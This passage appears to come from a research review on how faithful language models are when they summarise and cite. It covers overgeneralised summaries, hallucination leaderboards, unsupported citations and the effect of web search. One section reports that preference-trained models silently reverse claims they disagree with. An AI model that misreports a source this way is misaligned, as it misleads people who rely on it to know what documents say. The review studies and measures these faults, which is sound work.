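A summary can also go beyond its source without adding a new fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested this with 4,900 summaries from ten models. One of their examples is a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes:

| | Conclusion of the abstract | Summary by LLaMA 3.3 |
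|---|---|---|
| Result | "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar | "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | not mentioned |
| Period | 26 weeks | not mentioned |
| Body mass index | no effect | not mentioned |

The summary turns the result of one trial into a general statement about the drug. It also adds a claim that the drug is safe, which is not in the quoted conclusion.

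Peters and Chin-Yee counted such changes by looking for three kinds of broad conclusion: statements about a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), results in the present tense, and recommendations. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it contained at least one of these and the original contained none. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third recoded 100 of them without knowing where they came from. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.79–0.95).

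The next table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did. In the last column, the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 51% | not tested |
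| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70 billion | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones from the same developer, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. The clearest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, whose rates were 51% and 89%. They have the same number of parameters and ran at the same temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks words), so neither explains the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this.

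They also compared three models with human experts, using 100 full-length clinical articles that already had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of human summaries contained a broad conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, a little more than double.

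The overall count depends heavily on verb tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee count the summaries that overgeneralised and those that switched from past to present tense, and the two counts are identical for all eight combinations of model and prompt. Some of these switches are minor. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as one overgeneralisation, the same as the dulaglutide summary. The figures are good evidence that models routinely drop the signs that a result comes from one sample, but they don't show how often this would mislead a doctor.

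### Longer documents and newer models

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models on summarisation since 2023. Its hallucination rate is the share of summaries that its automatic checker, HHEM, flags as inconsistent with the source. On the original short documents, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7%, according to AlgeriaTech. Vectara then introduced a harder test to challenge newer models. The new test contains more than 7,700 articles of up to 24,000 words, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*.

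On the new test, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 13.6%. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) lists May rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Of the three Anthropic models, the smallest had the lowest rate, although they are different versions and the gaps are small.

The documents changed between the result of under 1% and the result of about 10%, so the jump doesn't mean that models got worse. Longer summaries alone could account for much of it. If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a 5-claim summary has about a 2.5% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a 25-claim summary has about a 12% chance.

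Models that recall more facts don't seem to be much more faithful to a document they are given. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives three models' scores on Google's FACTS tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on recall without search, GPT-5 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus 31%. They scored 69%, 70% and 62% respectively on faithfulness to a supplied document.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human summaries. They split each summary into claims and checked them against the source alone, using four automatic methods. The table shows the average score, which is roughly the share of claims that the source supports:

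| Source documents | Human summaries | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese fiction | 84% | 77–79% |
| Groups of news articles | 82% | 74–76% |
| Academic talks | 80% | 72–75% |
| European Union laws | 85% | 78–80% |
| Research papers, summarised for the public | 69% | 72–75% |

The human summaries did better on every kind of document except research papers. Human raters also found them more faithful than the models' summaries, but rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent. When the models judged the summaries of research papers, the human advantage in faithfulness was about twice as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest third. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because all four methods relied on GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, and checkers sometimes reject claims that the source supports.

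Short, narrow tasks give much better results. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of scientific papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partially supported the rest.

Professional work often involves far more material. *AnalystBench*, by Pham, Wang and colleagues, contains 20 report-writing tasks that require models to process millions of tokens of source documents. It tests whether those documents support the finished reports.

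Since 2023, outright invention has become rare when the source is short and the task is simple, but current models still add or distort claims in a noticeable share of summaries of long documents. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, so the rates they found may not apply to current ones.

### Summaries that silently correct the source

Preference training can also teach a model to change a claim it should report. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in whether the claim agreed with or contradicted what models generally accept. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

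Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26 points for the version with 70 billion. Asking the larger version to reason first widened its gap to 41 points. The published stages of Tülu 3 show where the problem arises. These results are for its 70-billion-parameter version on topics such as health misinformation and social bias:

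| | Faithful | Weakened the claim | Reversed the claim without saying so |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 91% | 2% | 6% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 36% | 5% | 47% |

If a document claims that a vaccine causes an illness, a summary might report that a study found no link. That statement is true, but it contradicts the document. A fact-checker who searched the web would approve the summary, even though it misleads anyone who needs to know what the document claims.

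This fault differs from adding details and occurs mainly when a document contradicts something the model has learned. When models didn't reason first, nearly all their summaries were faithful on topics such as politics, where they had no firm answer. The size of the gap doesn't show how misleading a model is, because refusals count as unfaithful. Among models that summarised without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32 points, but on the sensitive topics it refused 47% of the time and reversed the claim only 1% of the time.

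### When readers want more than the source

Readers often want a summary to explain things the source leaves out. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch responds to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake depends on what people think summaries are for. A patient who reads about a drug trial wants to know what it means for patients now, not only what happened to the participants. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and useful, but argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should keep the original's scope.

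The results for research papers in the comparison by Liu and colleagues support part of this objection. Human writers scored worst on these papers because they explained the findings to the public using background knowledge that the papers didn't contain. When the checkers could also search the web, the human scores rose to about the same level as on the other datasets. The instructions for this task invited explanations of technical terms, while the instructions for the other four forbade outside information. Checking a summary only against its source therefore penalises good explanations as much as invented claims.

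Even a true addition is a problem if readers think the source established it. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a doctor and patient who discuss blood sugar. If the summary states that the patient has diabetes, a later reader may mistake this guess for a diagnosis. Guessing that Johnny is Betsy's son does much less harm. In either case, the model could keep the inference and label it as one, for instance by writing "apparently their son".

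Broad statements are harder to label because people understand them differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in different ways. The sentence doesn't specify how many patients benefit, so a reader may assume a broader effect than the scientist intended.

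### Why checkers disagree about inferences

People agree fairly well on questions with a clear rule, such as whether a conclusion is in the present tense, but find it harder to decide where a reasonable inference ends. Ferracane and colleagues told their fact-checkers to mark new information unless it was common knowledge or a logical inference, so each checker had to judge whether "their son" followed from the dialogue. The passages the two checkers marked overlapped with an F1 score of 67%, where 100% is perfect agreement. This score covers all errors, so it doesn't prove that inferences caused most of the disagreement.

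Automatic checkers were also less accurate on the newer models' summaries. When Ferracane and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent with its dialogue, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 73% for the older systems and 60% for GPT-4 and Alpaca. Guessing would score 50%. Using a separate prompt for each kind of error, along with a few examples, raised the scores to 76% and 70%. The separate prompts helped most noticeably with circumstantial inferences.

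Even 70% accuracy is too low for routine use. Suppose 23% of summaries contain an error, as with GPT-4, and a checker correctly classifies 70% of the summaries with errors and 70% of those without. Only 41% of the summaries it flags would contain an error. It would also miss 30% of the summaries that contain errors, and errors that graders miss can survive training.

The same weakness affects leaderboards. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that specially trained detectors, including Vectara's HHEM, struggle on a difficult set of human-labelled summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) therefore introduces FaithJudge, which shows a language model how people labelled other summaries of the same article before it judges a new one. FaithJudge agrees with human judgements notably better than earlier automatic methods do. However, it needs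 human-labelled summaries of every article, so it can compare models on a fixed test but can't check a summary of a document that lacks them.

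## Answers with citations that do not support them

A model asked to answer an open question with sources has to choose them itself, whereas a user who wants a summary usually supplies the document. The model's citations can then fail in two ways. The source may not exist, as often happened when models recalled scholarly references from memory, or it may be real but not support the claim. Web search removes most nonexistent sources, because the model can copy the title of a real page. It also lets the model read the page's text, but many citations still point to real sources that don't support the claim.

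### Checking the source and the claim

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. Their benchmark has 950 starting questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They generated the research questions from abstracts published by 2023, half from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Another language model reads each conversation and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

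A program samples five claims from each answer and searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds per claim. It downloads web pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant passages (about 1,500 words at most) and gives them to a language model, which makes two checks:

- whether the cited source exists and the answer gives its details correctly
- whether the source supports the claim

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail at least one of these checks. Claims that fail are unsupported but not necessarily false. For example, the model may attribute a well-known fact to a paper that never mentions it. The rate is calculated per claim, so the share of answers with at least one failed claim is higher.

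Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. If it finds one, the whole answer counts as a hallucination. The benchmark's overall average therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims in three areas with the share of hallucinated answers in programming.

Earlier automatic checkers such as SAFE use only the snippets on a search results page, which may omit the passage that supports or contradicts a claim. To compare the methods, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. On whether the source supported the claim, SAFE agreed with them 82% of the time, OpenAI's web search agent 85% and the new judge 88%. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. With so few claims, the gap between the new judge and OpenAI's agent is only about four verdicts. The judge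 may miss a supporting passage in a long paper because of the word limit, which would make the measured rates of unsupported claims too high.

### A working link and a stronger claim

One failed claim in the paper by Fan and colleagues is that SimpleQA covers diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and is about SimpleQA, whose questions do cover diverse topics. But the questions were deliberately chosen to have answers that should not change over time. A reader who follows the citation will find the right paper and could easily miss the mistake.

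A claim can also go beyond its source without contradicting it. Suppose a page of medical guidance contains this sentence: "Consider drug B for adults whose blood pressure is still high after three months on drug A." Each of these invented answers links to that page:

| Answer | Link works | Topic matches | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B is an option for adults whose blood pressure is still high after three months on drug A. | yes | yes | yes |
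| Guidelines recommend drug B for adults with high blood pressure. | yes | yes | no |
| Drug B lowers blood pressure more than drug A does. | yes | yes | no |

The second answer changes "consider" to "recommend" and drops the condition about drug A. The drug, patients and illness match the page, so a quick check would seem to confirm the answer. Other guidelines may recommend drug B as the first treatment, but this page doesn't establish that. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same kind of broadening in summaries of medical research. The third answer adds a comparison of the drugs' strength, which someone might guess from the page, but patients could need drug B for other reasons.

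### Larger models and search

Fan and colleagues tested 15 model configurations without search and two with it. To limit costs, they used 100 of the starting questions in each area that required citations, and all 200 on programming. These are some of the hallucination rates:

| | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% |
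| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 96% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

Larger models did better in every area, but improved much more in some than in others. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate fell by more than 20 points on legal cases and programming, but by only 6 on research papers and 3 on medical guidelines. Fan and colleagues suggest that many web pages repeat the titles of papers and the names of functions, while details of what a paper found or how a function behaves usually appear only in the full source. This fits the evidence that models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones.

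Without search, the models had to cite sources they couldn't look up, and a model may state a fact correctly but be unable to identify a document that contains it. Their high rates therefore don't show that they were wrong about most of medicine. A chatbot that answered the same questions without citations could make just as many true statements without misattributing any.

Search cut the average rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2. There was no sign that it helped GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Claude on programming. Both did slightly worse with search, but the increases are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases varied by more than this when only its reasoning setting changed, from 29% at low effort to 34% at medium and 26% at high.

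More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on legal cases stayed at about 45% at every effort setting, although its checked claims cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

These models were current at the start of 2026. Some later models guess much less on short questions, so they may also make fewer unsupported claims. But a model can decline to answer a short question when it doesn't know the answer and still misreport a page it cites.

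### What search removes

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the share of claims that failed each check. A claim with a bad reference counts as a failure whatever its content, so subtracting the share with bad references from the total failure rate leaves the share that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The calculation gives these results:

| Research questions | Source nonexistent or described wrongly | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
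|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references from both models, but it left the share of GPT-5.2's claims whose source was real but did not support them almost unchanged. Among GPT-5.2's claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%. However, far more claims now had a real source, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. For Claude, the unsupported share among claims with a real source fell from 74% to 24%, which was enough to halve the number of unsupportive citations.

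The failures that remain when a model can search are harder for a reader to catch. Checking only whether each source exists and matches its description would catch 37% of GPT-5.2's failed claims without search but only 12% with search. For Claude, the figure drops from 46% to 24%. Working links are therefore weak evidence that an answer is well supported, and readers who trust an answer more because it has links may miss the remaining errors.

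*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, describes SourceCheckup, a system that tests whether cited sources support the medical statements in models' answers. Some answers with valid links were not fully supported by their sources, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

### Which sources a model chooses

Fan and colleagues think GPT-5.2 and Claude differed partly because they chose different kinds of sources. Claude cited many more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found the right paper but had to rely on its abstract or a search snippet for details.

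If so, Claude's lower rate doesn't necessarily make it the better research assistant. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and to match with a general claim, but it may be a poor source for a question about a specialised method. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists and supports a claim from whether it suits the user's purpose. The benchmark's two checks don't measure suitability, which for a medical decision depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and the patients it included. A decade-old study of adults might fully support a sentence about a drug and still be the wrong source for a child's treatment.

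Search can also go wrong before a model cites anything. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which researchers asked six models with search tools about same-day BBC news in six languages. Models were more likely to answer incorrectly when they retrieved a document that lacked the necessary facts. Even the right document helps little if the model has had too little training in the document's language.

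### Obscure papers and invented ones

A model can know enough about a paper to cite it but not enough to report what it found. Fan and colleagues explored this by asking models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Both sets used the same question templates. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure real ones.

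Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items leave no consistent trace in the training data, while obscure real items often leave a faint one. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls the faint-trace case a "dangerous middle zone", in which the question seems answerable and the model fills in the missing specifics with likely details. This would explain why a model can cite the right title and authors but describe the contents wrongly. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody checked what the models had seen in training.

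A direct question about an unfamiliar painting makes it easy for a model to answer "I don't know". The requests in the tests of invented software packages were worded as if the packages existed, and most models accepted that they did. This difference in wording may explain why the results seem to conflict.

On these short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without it, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with thinking.

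### Mistakes carried into later answers

In the three areas that required citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations continued. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier mistakes, which remain in the input for each new answer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones.

Repetition is probably only part of the cause. At least 80% of the incorrect references did not reappear, so many of the errors in later answers must have been new. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more specific details, which are harder to support. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues found that these conversations usually moved from a broad request, such as building a program, to a narrow one, such as fixing a function, which left less for the model to make up. The opposite trends suggest that the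 kind of follow-up question matters as much as the number of earlier answers.

A user who finds a false reference can start a new conversation, which removes the mistake from the model's context and reduces the risk that the model will repeat it.

### The case for search

Web search helps reduce simple factual errors. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Because the dataset itself contains errors, there is little room for improvement.

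Search also helps most where a model's memory is weakest. On the part of Google's FACTS tests that allows search, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73%, GPT-5 78% and Gemini 3 Pro 84%, as Hacks/Hackers reported. Claude scored more than twice as high as it did on recall without search, and the gap between the best and worst of the three models was 11 points, compared with 46 without search. The two tests use different questions, so the differences don't measure the effect of search exactly, but search probably explains part of such large gains.

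Both tests are consistent with the results on citations. When a question has one short answer, a page often states it outright, and the model only has to find and copy it. An open question about medical guidelines requires the model to choose what matters, combine several passages and express them in its own words. It can get the main answer right and still cite a source for a detail that the source doesn't contain. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that retrieval can improve medical answers without eliminating hallucinations.

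### Looking up every statement

One objection to relying on search is that a model can't look up everything it writes. Fan and colleagues had people label ten answers, which contained about 12 claims each. At up to five searches per claim, checking one answer could take 60 searches, and the model would also have to read the results. Checking is also slow for people, who took around ten hours to label the answers because they had to understand the papers before judging the claims.

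The cost of searching is a weaker objection than it appears. The searches cost about a cent per answer, or 11 cents for all ten, and running the language model that read the sources cost more. The total would be a small price for a legal brief or a treatment plan, though it might be too much for every casual question.

A developer could have a second program check each claim after the model writes its answer. Suppose an answer has 12 claims, 4 of them unsupported, and the checker classifies 88% of both the supported and the unsupported claims correctly:

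| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| After deleting every claim the checker rejects | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6% |

The checker would remove most of the unsupported claims, along with about one good claim. This estimate is probably optimistic, because 88% is the judge's overall agreement with people on a small sample, and the judge may do worse on subtle exaggerations than on obvious mismatches.

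Some statements can't be established by citing a single page. "Most guidelines agree on this" depends on which guidelines the model has read, and "no study has tested this in children" depends on a search having missed nothing. In these cases, the model can report what it searched and what it found. Even when a suitable page exists, the model has to identify which sentences need checking and then report the page accurately, which models often fail to do in summaries.

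If the software doesn't check the claims, the reader has to. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that people with health questions may lack the time, specialist knowledge, language skills or database access to check them, and that by then they already have a convenient answer.
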